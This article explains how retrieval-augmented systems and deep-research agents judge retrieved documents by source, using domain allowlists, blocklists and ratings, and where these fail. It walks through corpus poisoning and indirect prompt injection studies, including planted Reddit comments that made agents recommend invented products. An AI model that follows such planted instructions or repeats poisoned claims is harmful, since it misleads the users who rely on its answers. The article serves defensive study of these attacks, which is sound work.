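# Filtering and Weighting Retrieved Documents by Their Source

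## What does it mean to judge a retrieved document by its origin?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model as the basis for its answer. The documents come from a corpus, which may be a company's files, a copy of Wikipedia or the live web. Developers use RAG because a model's training ends at a fixed point and leaves out most private documents. RAG also lets anyone who can write to the corpus influence the answers, even without access to the model.

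Origin-based defenses judge a document by its provenance, the record of where a text came from, who wrote it and how it reached the corpus. Some admit only documents from listed websites or approved contributors. Others rank less trusted sources lower, or have the system attach an origin label that tells the model where a passage came from. Publishers can also sign documents digitally. How well these defenses work depends largely on how much text each provenance record covers and at which step the system checks it.

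### How documents become an answer

Microsoft, in *How developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to improve AI output*, describes the usual pipeline for a fixed collection of documents. Its four stages break down into six steps:

1. Ingest: the system collects source documents, such as PDFs, web pages and internal articles, and cleans them.
2. Split: it cuts each document into passages, since a whole document is usually too long and too mixed to match against a question.
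3. Index: an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The system stores the vector with the passage and with metadata such as source, permissions and timestamp.
4. Retrieve: when a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and picks the closest passages. Experiments commonly take the top 5, 10 or 15.
5. Rank: many systems rescore these candidates and keep the best.
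6. Generate: software puts the surviving passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes the answer.

From step 3 onwards, a pipeline built this way already has a rough record of where each passage came from, and it can use this to filter passages when a question comes in.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) contrasts closed document stores with deep-research agents. The operator of a closed store knows the sources in advance and limits who can write to it. A deep-research agent breaks a question into many live web searches and writes a report from the results. Its operator doesn't control which pages are ingested, because the search engine does that, and the pages may change between runs.

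An attacker therefore faces two obstacles, write access and reaching the model, and their relative difficulty depends on the corpus. Getting into a closed store is the hard part. On the web anybody can publish, but getting a page into the results is difficult enough to sustain a search-optimization industry that Zhang and colleagues put at more than $80 billion a year. (Posting on Reddit or editing Wikipedia, whose pages search engines already return, gets an attacker past much of both.)

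### False content and hidden instructions

Corpus poisoning, one of two ways planted text can do harm, means planting false or slanted text where a system will retrieve it, so that the system's answers change. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents its attack as the first of this kind on RAG. With five planted texts per question in a corpus of about 2.7 million texts, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions on one dataset. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives a smaller example from a study of an AI assistant's stored memory. The user has 20 Spotify playlists, but a planted record, written as ordinary chat, gives the number as 15.

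Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in retrieved text so that the model acts on them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. The model receives the operator's directions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one run of text, and nothing forces it to treat the passages only as information. *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (Help Net Security) describes a demonstration called GeminiJack, in which instructions were placed in a Google Docs file or a calendar entry. When a company's AI search retrieved the file or entry, the instructions made it send data to an outside server.

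A content screen can recognize an instruction addressed to a model by its form, but it can't recognize a false number that way. Karunanidhi tested this on Aegis, a memory system built by the author's own company. Its four-stage content screen caught 83.2% of 250 indirect injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless text seeded with suspicious words. The same screen rejected none of 360 plainly worded false memories. Those memories made up 1.2% of the corpus and cut the assistant's accuracy on 120 test questions from 85% to 30%. This is one author's preprint about one system, but a vendor has little reason to invent a failure in its own product.

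### Judging the words or judging the source

Karunanidhi concludes from the zero that a scanner seeing only the text cannot tell a false statement from a true one, because it would need to know the answer already. That holds for a scanner that reads one text at a time, but a system can also compare the retrieved passages with each other. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate open model. It runs the question alone through the model, then again with each retrieved passage added, and records how far each passage shifts the model's internal state. It then subtracts the shift that all passages share, which mostly reflects the topic, and discards the passages whose remaining shift is far from the majority's.

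Quan and colleagues' method reduced attack success in their tests, and they prove that it removes all the planted passages under certain conditions. These include that planted passages make up fewer than half of those retrieved, and that planted and honest passages lie apart in the model's internal space. They do not claim that every false document meets the second condition. Because the method judges passages by comparing them with one another, an attacker who supplies most of them also sets the standard of truth. The PoisonedRAG experiments come close to this situation, with five planted texts competing for five retrieval places.

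Content checks also have to keep up with changing attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 works and found that many defenses look for unusual text, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus. They recommend basing defenses on provenance, behavior across many queries, or a passage's causal influence on the answer.

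A check on a document's origin is harder to pass by rewriting than a check on its text, because an attacker controls the wording completely but the place of publication only partly. Anyone with a language model can easily produce a paragraph in the style of a tax authority, but placing it on the authority's website requires an account there, an accomplice or a break-in.

That argument is only as strong as the limits on who can publish at the source, so it barely applies to a site where anyone can register and post. It can also fail inside the system. Karunanidhi cites an argument by Louck that an agent may hide a text's origin by summarizing an untrusted page and then filing the summary as its own note. Louck proposes binding the origin to the text when the system first records it.

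### How much text does one origin cover?

"Where did this come from?" has several correct answers for the same sentence, and they differ in how many people could have written it.

| Unit | Example | Who could have written a given sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | a whole forum or encyclopedia | staff, and anyone with posting rights |
| Page | one discussion thread | anyone who posted in that thread |
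| Author | one account | whoever controls the account |
| Edit | one revision of a wiki page | whoever saved that revision |
| Passage | a few sentences cut from a page | one person or several, depending on the cut |

On a site where a small staff writes everything, these units give nearly the same answer, so a rule about the domain loses little. Their answers differ on sites that carry user-generated content (UGC), meaning text that ordinary account holders can post or edit. Zhang and colleagues added promotional text to the end of complete Reddit threads, where it made up 0.5% to 4% of the words. A label naming the thread as the source would have been accurate, but a judgment of the whole thread would have rested almost entirely on what honest users wrote.

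Removal tests in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) show that a single planted passage can be enough for an attack to succeed. The PoisonedRAG attack planted five passages for each of 100 questions and produced the attacker's intended answer to 92 of them. When those 92 answers were regenerated with only one planted passage present at a time, at least one passage was enough by itself in 91 cases. A rule that catches four out of five planted passages may therefore fail to stop the attack.

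Many systems discard the finer units of origin. Co-STORM, one of the open deep-research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, merges all text from one web address into a single string, so individual commenters can no longer be told apart. Aegis classifies a text by the channel through which it arrived, a coarser unit than the domain. It treats what the user typed as internal, and web content, tool output and writes from other agents as untrusted. A program that writes to the memory may lower the trust level of its own text but cannot raise it above the program's own level.

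Smaller units of origin are harder to judge and track. An account with three posts has almost no record, whereas a domain has thousands of pages on which to build a reputation, and a system that tracks edits has to store and look up far more provenance. But most failures of origin checks come from trusting a large unit for reasons that apply to only part of it.

### Four places to use origin

A system can act on a document's origin at four points. An admission rule determines whether the document enters the corpus. A retrieval filter leaves the document in the corpus but excludes it from the candidates for a given question. A ranking weight combines the document's relevance with a numerical trust score for its source, so that a less trusted source needs a better match to appear. A label in the prompt identifies the source and leaves the weighing to the model. On the live web, the operator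 has no admission step, so a domain list applied to search results serves as both admission rule and filter.

Xu and colleagues counted 64 attack papers, 42 of which describe attacks that begin by planting material before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defense papers they counted deal mainly with that stage, and two of those describe ways to trace the responsible passages after an attack instead of keeping them out.

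The effect of each control point is easier to see with the chance of a successful attack written as a product:

P(success) = P(admitted) × P(retrieved | admitted) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The bar means "given that". "Retrieved" here means that the planted text reaches the prompt, and "adopted" means that the answer reflects it. The formula follows from the order of events, since a model cannot adopt a text that never reached it. Admission control acts on the admission factor, filters and ranking weights act on the retrieval factor, and labels act on the adoption factor. With invented numbers:

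| Defense | Admitted | Retrieved | Adopted | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.270 |
| Stricter admission | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Filter or ranking weight | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Label in the prompt | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.216 |
| All of them | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.024 |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because the factors are not independent. Suppose an allowlist, a list of permitted sources, cuts admission from 0.90 to 0.20. If nothing else changed, success would fall to 0.06. But the planted texts that still get in are on trusted sites, so a trust score ranks them higher and a label makes them more credible. If retrieval then rises to 0.80 and adoption to 0.70, success is 0.112, nearly double the first estimate.

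The table also describes a single planted document. If an attacker planted five, each with an independent 0.27 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 79%. Origin rules break that independence when the documents share a domain, because the rule blocks or permits all five together.

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) measured the two later factors by planting one false passage for each of 921 questions in a corpus of Wikipedia passages. An attack succeeded if the answer conveyed the false claim and did not give the correct one. In a plain RAG pipeline, the planted passage was among the ten retrieved for about 61.5% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 52.1% of those. The attack succeeded on 32.8% of all questions, slightly more than the 32.0% obtained by multiplying the two factors. The difference probably comes from questions on which the model made the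 same mistake without seeing the planted passage.

Korn then tried a passage that repeated the question, to make retrieval more likely, and cast doubt on competing sources. Retrieval rose to nearly 100% and success to 83.0%. Better retrieval alone would have raised success to about 52%, so persuasion accounted for more of the gain than retrieval did, and Korn's own breakdown shows the same for three of the four system designs tested. Adoption also depends on the system. An agent that could run further searches accepted the plain false passage in 17.1% of the cases where it retrieved it, a third of the rate for the simple pipeline.

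Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of decomposition for web agents. They define exposure as the share of runs in which planted text is retrieved and reaches the model. With one altered page per topic, exposure for Co-STORM was 60.6%. The invented product or business appeared in 30.7% of all reports, or about half of the exposed runs.

Neither experiment measures whether an attacker's text would be admitted to the corpus. Korn inserted the passages directly, and Zhang and colleagues simulated the posts for ethical reasons, so no moderator had a chance to delete them. Zhang and colleagues point out that work on RAG poisoning generally assumes write access. A published attack success rate of 90% therefore applies only to attackers whose text is already in the corpus. It doesn't measure how well a system keeps that text out, which is where origin ought to help most.

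An origin check, when it works, narrows down who could have written a text. A digital signature narrows this further, to the holders of one key. Neither shows whether the text is true. Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue for pizza sauce based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke, and a perfect provenance record would have correctly identified the joke's author, date and thread. A text from an untrusted channel may also be accurate, and an official document may be out of date. Karunanidhi considers origin labels practical because software can record how a text arrived without assessing whether it is right. Provenance is still not a complete defense, because origin is at best correlated with malice or error.

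## How do domain allowlists and blocklists work, and where do they fail?

A domain list is the simplest source-based rule for a system that searches the live web. It names either the sites to allow (an allowlist) or the sites to exclude (a blocklist). Software can apply either one without reading a page, because it only compares the page's address with the entries.

OpenAI's sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide uses both an allowlist and a blocklist. The allowlist has five entries, all medical databases or health agencies, and the blocklist has Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The blocklist has no effect here because the allowlist already excludes those three sites. How much protection such a list gives depends first on where the system checks it.

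### Requests and rules

A list is weakest when it is in the prompt. Another of OpenAI's semaglutide samples has no filter and only asks the model to prioritize reliable sources such as the World Health Organization. The model will probably comply most of the time, but an instruction planted in a retrieved page can contradict that request. The model has also already read the page by the time it decides whether to rely on it.

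Before OpenAI offered a domain filter, developers put domain restrictions in the prompt. In *Restricting Responses API Web Search to Specific Domains*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user added a "site:" search operator to the prompt and found that it seemed to work, though the answer didn't include the exact address of its source. Anthropic tells administrators of its government product that organization instructions guide the model's responses but "are not an enforced restriction", and points them to a network setting for limiting which hosts the model can reach.

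A domain list is binding when software outside the model checks it, because nothing the model reads can then change the result. WiLine, in a tutorial on agent tools, judges a restriction by where it is enforced and whether the agent can change it. A restriction can be enforced in three places that the agent can't change.

**The search provider can apply the list.** The developer sends the list with the query, and the provider drops results that don't comply. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains, but only in its current search tool, not in the older preview tool or the search models of its Chat Completions interface. Software between the developer and the provider can also drop the list before it reaches the provider. LiteLLM, a gateway that translates requests between providers, listed its domain filter as ignored for Amazon's search tool in documentation written before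 Amazon added its own filters.

The provider's filter may also let blocked domains through. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 test cases, about 6%. One user's test is unconfirmed, but anyone can repeat it because OpenAI will, on request, return the full list of addresses consulted.

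Agents also open pages directly by URL, which a filter on search results doesn't cover. The fetch tool in Anthropic's API opens only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, including those from earlier fetches. A link planted on an allowed page therefore lets the agent open a page outside the allowed domains, unless the fetch tool has its own domain list.

A fetch list has the opposite gap, because it can leave search results unfiltered. In Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, ordinary chats can't fetch anything until an administrator lists some hosts, but the list doesn't apply to web search. When a company connects its own search server, the app can take in up to 6,000 characters per search from unlisted sites (ten results with 600-character snippets), which is enough for a planted passage. In the app's coding sessions, the same list pre-approves hosts for page fetches but doesn't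 block others, and in the default mode the app fetches from those without asking the user.

Checking addresses before fetching them also limits what data can leave the system, since a request can carry private data in the address itself. Willison (2025), in *10th September 2025*, considered an allowlist much stronger protection against this than Anthropic's rule about earlier addresses, provided the listed domains cannot leak data themselves.

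A web server can answer a request by redirecting the software to another address. If the software checks only the first address, an allowlisted site can redirect it to a site that isn't on the list. Anthropic's Claude Desktop checks every redirect target before sending the next request. Docker's fetch tool for agents strips credentials when a redirect leads to a different host. This keeps a password from leaking, but the software needs a separate check to decide whether to admit the text at the new address.

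Companies can also route Claude Desktop's fetches through their own server, which follows redirects that the app cannot detect. If a rule denies a named site, Anthropic makes every fetch fail unless the server reports the page's final address. This seems the right default, because without that address the app cannot check whether the rule applies.

### When the administrator and the agent disagree

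In August 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) added site filters to the web search in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents. According to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026), the agent can pass include and exclude lists with each search, and an administrator can set both lists on the gateway that carries the agent's calls. HKU SPACE's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore*, a repost of the AWS guide, gives a limit of 100 entries for each of the four lists.

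Letting the agent write its own list would be dangerous without the administrator's, because a planted instruction could tell it to search only the attacker's site. According to WiLine, AWS settles conflicts by intersecting the allow lists and combining the block lists:

usable sites = (administrator's includes ∩ agent's includes) − (administrator's excludes ∪ agent's excludes)

Here, an include list that nobody has set allows the whole web. Suppose the administrator includes health.example and trials.example and excludes forum.health.example. After reading a planted page, the agent asks for health.example and miracle.example. It can retrieve pages only from health.example, the one domain on both lists, and forum.health.example stays excluded.

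The agent can only narrow the set of sites the administrator allowed, but narrowing can still do harm. If one allowed site carries a planted claim and another carries the correction, a misled agent can exclude the second without breaking any rule. To prevent this, the administrator would have to require a minimum number of sources, which a domain filter doesn't do.

Anthropic's interface, by contrast, accepts either an allowlist or a blocklist in a request and returns an error if both are sent, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation. For organization-wide lists, spinchange, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's documentation, reports that a request can only narrow the organization's list and that a mismatch produces an error. Anthropic's current page doesn't include that rule, so the rule may have changed.

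One clear advantage of an error over silent narrowing is that the developer finds out about the problem. In Anthropic's tool, a search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error, so an application can easily treat a search whose results were all excluded by the domain list as evidence that nobody has written about the topic.

### How an entry matches an address

An exact entry matches one host, such as docs.example.com. A subdomain rule extends an entry to its subdomains, so example.com also covers docs.example.com. A path entry covers only part of a site, such as example.com/blog. A wildcard is a character, usually an asterisk, that stands for any text in its position.

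Vendors combine allowlists and blocklists differently, and the rules vary even among Anthropic's own products. The first two columns below follow Anthropic's *Server tools*, and the third follows its documentation for Claude Desktop and Claude for Government.

| Entry | Web search, programming interface | Web fetch, programming interface | Claude Desktop host list |
|---|---|---|---|
| example.com | the site and all its subdomains | the site and all its subdomains | that host only |
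| docs.example.com | that subdomain only | that subdomain only | that host only |
| example.com/blog | pages under that path | nothing | takes host names, not paths |
| *.example.com | rejected with an error | rejected with an error | all subdomains, but not example.com itself |

Some of these differences can open or close far more than the administrator intended. A path entry never matches a web fetch, so it has no effect on a fetch allowlist or blocklist. The mistake is worse on a blocklist because it is easy to miss. An administrator who copies example.com from one product to the other also loses every subdomain. Claude Desktop ignores a wildcard for a whole top-level domain, so *.gov admits no government sites.

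OpenAI's search includes subdomains automatically, as Anthropic's does. But OpenAI's sample allowlist has www.cdc.gov, which, read strictly, excludes the agency's other subdomains. To find out whether an entry like this covers them, an operator has to run a few searches and check the addresses that come back.

### A wildcard on a shared host

Subdomain matching assumes that whoever owns a domain also controls the names under it. Hosting services break that assumption, because they give each customer a name under the service's own domain.

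Suppose a company called Acme publishes its manuals at acme.pages.example, on a service where anyone can open an account and choose an unused name. The administrator wants the assistant to read the manuals and adds *.pages.example to the allowlist, so that the list still works if Acme creates another site.

| Address | Matches *.pages.example? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| acme.pages.example | yes | Acme |
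| manuals.acme.pages.example | yes | Acme |
| acme-support.pages.example | yes | whoever took the name first |
| pages.example | no | the hosting service |

An attacker can take the third name without breaking into anything, and the page will look like Acme's to a person skimming the citations. If the service has a million customers, the entry extends Acme's trust to all of them. Entering pages.example on a search list that includes subdomains has the same effect, but without an asterisk that a reviewer might notice.

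The fix is to list acme.pages.example exactly and add new sites by hand. A checker can catch many of these mistakes by comparing each entry with the Public Suffix List, which volunteers maintain under Mozilla. It lists domains under which unrelated parties can register names, including those of many hosting services.

Some hosts separate customers by path instead, as in pages.example/acme. Anthropic's search tool can filter by path, but its fetch tool can only allow or block the whole host. Anthropic also warns that if an allowlisted host serves many organizations, as a cloud provider's endpoint does, an agent's shell command can use it to send data to someone else's account.

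### When a listed name changes hands

Anthropic notes that its host list matches names, not the network addresses they resolve to. With this design, which is the usual one, an entry still matches after a different party takes control of the name.

This can happen when a registration lapses. For example, a small research group loses its funding, nobody renews the domain, and a buyer puts up new pages at an address that is still on allowlists. The links and citations that got the site onto those lists still point to it.

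It can also happen to one subdomain while the main site is unaffected. A company points events.example.com at a rented cloud service, later cancels the service, and forgets to delete the pointer. If the cloud provider lets another customer claim the abandoned resource, that customer can publish at events.example.com. An allowlist entry for example.com that automatically includes subdomains would admit those pages, but an exact entry for www.example.com would not. The safety of a broad entry therefore depends on whether the company deletes its old pointers, which the allowlist's operator usually cannot see.

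A site can be compromised without changing owners. An intruder who gets an editor's password can alter a page at its usual address, and the page will still pass every domain check. The problem may continue after the owner fixes the page, because Anthropic's fetch tool caches pages and may return an older version.

Publishers also choose to host some outside text. Newspapers carry press releases and syndicated columns, universities host personal pages, and software sites mirror other people's documentation. A web archive that saves pages on request can hold a copy of nearly anything, so allowlisting one comes close to allowlisting the whole web. Pages that visitors can edit cause the same problem on a larger scale.

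### What each list does with an unknown domain

Allowlists and blocklists treat familiar sites the same way, but an allowlist excludes any domain that nobody has considered, while a blocklist admits it. Almost all of the web's hundreds of millions of domains fall into this group.

If a blocklist blocks an attacker's site, the attacker can register a new domain for a few dollars, and the operator has to find the site again. To get past an allowlist, the attacker must get text onto one of the listed sites, which may be easy or hard but takes more than buying a domain name.

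Look-alike names also get past blocklists more easily than allowlists. Anthropic warns that a domain spelled with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to one spelled with the Latin letter and slip past a filter. A blocklist lets the look-alike through because that spelling isn't listed. An allowlist in Latin characters should exclude it, unless the software converts one spelling to the other or the administrator pasted the look-alike into the list.

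The errors also differ in how visible they are. Users complain when an allowlist is too short, because answers are missing or thin, but a blocklist that is too short produces answers that look normal and rest on a bad page. For a narrow subject with known authorities, such as drug safety, the allowlist is clearly better. For open-ended research, a blocklist may be the only practical option, but it mostly removes known nuisances and is a weak defense against someone trying to get a page past it.

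Allowlists and blocklists work best together when a good domain has a bad section. For example, an operator can include example.com and exclude community.example.com. AWS's four lists allow this directly, but Anthropic's search tool takes only one list per request, so the operator has to name each acceptable subdomain.

### Who rates publishers, and do the raters agree?

Few operators can judge thousands of publishers themselves. Some vendors keep a blocklist for their customers. In coding sessions, for example, Claude Desktop checks with Anthropic's servers whether a domain is on a blocklist before fetching from it. Several organizations publish ratings of news sites, which an operator can turn into a list.

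NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists as raters, scores sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. The criterion with the most weight is whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, and others cover corrections, the separation of news from opinion, and disclosure of ownership. Ad Fontes Media has analysts with differing politics rate individual articles for reliability and bias, then combines the ratings into a score for the outlet. Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller independent site, looks at sourcing and failed fact checks. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of frequently disputed sources and decide by discussion on verdicts such as "generally reliable" and "deprecated".

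Although these methods differ considerably, Lin, Lasser, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) found in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that six sets of expert ratings generally correlated highly. They then combined the sets into a single rating of 11,520 domains.

A high correlation means that raters put sites in a similar order, but they may still set different cutoffs. Two raters could rank ten sites identically while one fails three and the other fails five, so an operator who switched raters would change the status of two sites. Agreement also doesn't prove the raters right, since they may share the same assumptions about good journalism. Still, the result suggests that the choice of rater matters less than the choice of cutoff.

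List size is a more practical obstacle. A list capped at 100 entries holds less than 1% of those 11,520 domains, so an operator who wants to use all the ratings has to apply them in separate software after the search results come back. The ratings also cover news, so they are of little use for equipment manuals, shops or local businesses, the areas where Zhang and colleagues planted their invented products.

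## How do attackers use pages on sites that people trust?

A marketer can post a new comment on a Reddit thread that search engines already return, and a rule that filters or weights pages by domain will treat it like every other comment there. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested how often one sentence added to such a page ends up in the reports of deep-research agents.

### The same pages, whatever the wording

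They began with 230 questions on which strangers' advice is useful and a recommendation is worth money, such as which antivirus program to buy or where to have brunch in Detroit. They had GPT-5.1 reword each question ten ways and filled in different cities or products for some, which produced 4,334 questions. They then chose 11 topic clusters at random, containing 176 questions in total. The questions lean towards subjects that people discuss on Reddit, and the researchers don't claim that the set represents web searches in general.

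Three open agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) researched all 176 questions through the same Google search service. User-generated pages made up 17% of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% for STORM and 23% for OmniThink, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. The true shares are probably higher, since the team counted only eight large platforms. It left out Xfinity's customer forum and Yelp, for example, which some of the sample reports cite.

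These pages would be of little use to an attacker if they differed every time. The team therefore measured each page's recurrence within a topic:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions in the topic

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. The number of such pages varied a lot by topic. STORM retrieved 48 on cancelling Comcast's internet service but only one on weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities' sites fill those results. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so a single edit to one of those pages could reach both agents.

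### What 13 words did

To simulate a post, the team chose, for each agent and topic, the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in runs without an attack. Their software intercepted the agent's searches. When the chosen page appeared in the real results, the software added about 13 words to the text that the agent received, recommending an invented restaurant, dating app or cancellation service. If the search engine didn't return the page, the attack had no effect.

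The table gives the results. A report "names the invention" if the made-up product or business appears in its text.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, one page altered | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports naming the invention, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Reports naming the invention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| All runs, three pages altered | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
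| All runs, a whole subreddit altered | 40.7% | 51.4% | 20.0% |

The third row is the product of the two above it, apart from rounding, because no report named the invention unless the agent had received the planted text. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. A model can repeat a common falsehood without retrieving it, as probably happened in Korn's experiment, but it won't guess the name of a restaurant that doesn't exist. The study's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the second row, which leaves out runs in which the agent didn't retrieve the page. Over all runs, the range is 22% to 37%.

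Altering a whole subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums, raised STORM's exposure to 90.3%. OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but OmniThink used the planted text less often, so the attack on it was slightly less effective than altering one page.

These exposure figures overstate the attacker's chances in one respect. The software added the words to the snippet, the 25 words or so of text that a search engine shows with each result. On the live web, the search engine chooses which words of a long thread to show, and a new comment would often not be among them. So 60.6% is how often the page came back, and the chance that a real comment would appear in the snippet is lower. The authors call their placement at the end of the text conservative, which is fair for long pages but less so for snippets.

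The team also varied the length of the planted text on the Comcast topic. When the text was 8 words long, Co-STORM cited the altered page in every exposed run but named the invention in only 15% of them. It named the invention in 72% of exposed runs at 13 words and in all of them at about 21 words. The text must apparently be long enough for the model to build a recommendation from it. These rates are rough, since the main experiment got 41% with the same topic, the same agent and text of about the same length.

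The results also varied by subject. Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of exposed runs and an invented cryptocurrency in 30%. For STORM, the figures were 100% and 0%. The authors guess that an unknown roadside-assistance company fits naturally among alternatives to a motoring club, while a model is more likely to treat an unknown coin as suspect.

### Full threads and a filter that helped

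Reddit blocks simple page requests, so the three agents normally see only the snippet of a Reddit page. To test what happens when an agent reads the whole thread, Zhang and colleagues took complete threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from a Reddit archive. They added about 130 words to the end of the three threads that each agent retrieved most often. This test no longer depends on which words a search engine picks for its snippet.

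Among exposed runs, Co-STORM named the invention in 52.5%, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. In the comparable snippet test, which also altered three pages, the rates were 61.9%, 52.4% and 41.7%. Burying the planted text under a thousand genuine words therefore lowered the rates by only 9 to 12 percentage points, although the planted text was also ten times as long.

OmniThink was the hardest agent to mislead in both tests because of how it selects text. It splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters, turns them into vectors, and keeps the three pieces closest in meaning to each section of the report. Pieces about the section's exact subject often displace a general recommendation. Co-STORM instead puts every retrieved snippet into its notes, and it cited the altered page in every exposed run.

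OmniThink's filter selects for relevance, and a false statement can be highly relevant. The attack was designed without knowledge of the filter. An attacker who wrote text to pass it would probably do better, just as Korn's passages did better when they repeated the question.

The team also tried to detect the planted text by its style, using a perplexity filter, which drops passages that are too unpredictable to a language model. Such filters catch the garbled strings that some earlier poisoning attacks produced. But the planted recommendations were more fluent than real Reddit comments, so the filter would have discarded honest comments first. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because an attacked report resembled its own clean version more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. Blocking all eight platforms stops the attack but also removes the honest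 advice on them.

Another test measured whether altered text could make Co-STORM recommend a medical supplement compound that doesn't exist. It used 460 questions from posts in supplement subreddits, mostly about compounds with little evidence behind them. The altered text reached the agent in 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) named the compound. When the text reached it, Co-STORM named the compound 46.5% of the time, about the same rate as before. The overall rate was lower almost entirely because the altered text reached the agent less often, since the questions were more varied and a single page rarely covered many of them. Even so, 10% is a high rate for compounds that people may inject.

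All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and the study doesn't repeat the attack with a stronger model. The rates for exposed runs may therefore not hold for current products. Exposure rates are more likely to hold, because they depend more on the search engine than on the model.

### What commercial systems cite

Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial products because OpenAI and Google run the searches on their own servers, where the team's software couldn't intercept them. The team could only count how often the products cited the eight platforms. These platforms received 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%).

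According to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, OpenAI's product appears to filter such pages out aggressively. A list of citations can't confirm this, because an agent can use a page without citing it. More importantly, the article notes that the study doesn't prove that anyone has fooled a particular consumer chatbot in real use.

Counting eight platforms also misses the rest of the web, where publishing can be just as easy. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, proposed a broader measure. Their content-injection barrier is the practical difficulty of publishing text with the authority of a given kind of publisher. They applied it to questions about political parties, and sorted every cited page in three steps:

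1. If the page is on a website of the party in question, it is a primary source.
2. Otherwise, two AI models with web search look at the address and the domain's registration record and assign the publisher to a category. The authors decide when the models disagree.
3. The category determines the barrier.

| Barrier | Publishers |
|---|---|
| Primary | the party that the question is about |
| Opponent | rival parties |
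| Low | open platforms such as Reddit and X, and sites that individuals run themselves |
| Medium | news media, and companies outside the media |
| High | universities and governments |

Source filtering and weighting use a page's publisher because content is easy to imitate. In the Doppelganger operation, which EU DisinfoLab exposed in 2022, propagandists set up more than 700 sites that copied the look of real news media. A system that rates a page's text and layout could mistake such a copy for the original, but the copy's domain registration would not match the original's.

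The researchers ran the measurement on September 4, 2025, with 20 questions on each of 14 American and Japanese parties. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026) repeated it in May 2026 with 33 questions on each of 13 parties. The table shows the shares of citations that can be compared between the two measurements.

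| | US, 2025 | US, 2026 | Japan, 2025 | Japan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, primary sources | 43.9% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, primary sources | 28.1% | 16.5% | 60.9% | 53.7% |
| Gemini Flash, low-barrier sources | 30.9% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 17.2% |

In 2026, GPT-5 took almost nothing from low-barrier sources (0.1% or less in both countries). For American parties, Claude relied mainly on news media and companies (59.3%). I wouldn't read the columns as a trend, because the questions, some of the parties and the version of Gemini changed between the two years. The differences between systems are large and more reliable than the changes between years.

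The introduction to the 2025 paper puts low-barrier sources at about 30% of citations, but that figure matches only Gemini's results for American parties. OpenAI's share for those parties was at most 8%, because the other published categories add up to 92%.

In 2026, AI systems cited a party's own sites far less often in answers about the governing party in the United States than in answers about other American parties. For the Republican Party, its own sites made up 0.9% of citations from both Claude and Gemini and 10.3% from GPT-5. For the other parties, the shares were 21.3% from Claude, 19.8% from Gemini and 86.8% from GPT-5. Mochizuki and colleagues suggest that people write so much about a governing party that its own pages get lost in the results. The systems mostly cited news media instead, where outsiders can place content less easily than on Reddit but more easily than on a party's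 own website. The user's stated politics had almost no effect on which kinds of source the systems cited.

Both studies also compared the wording of answers with the cited pages and found that answers generally followed low-barrier sources less closely than primary ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attacker in the Cornell experiments needed to get just one name into the report, and a loose paraphrase can still include that name.

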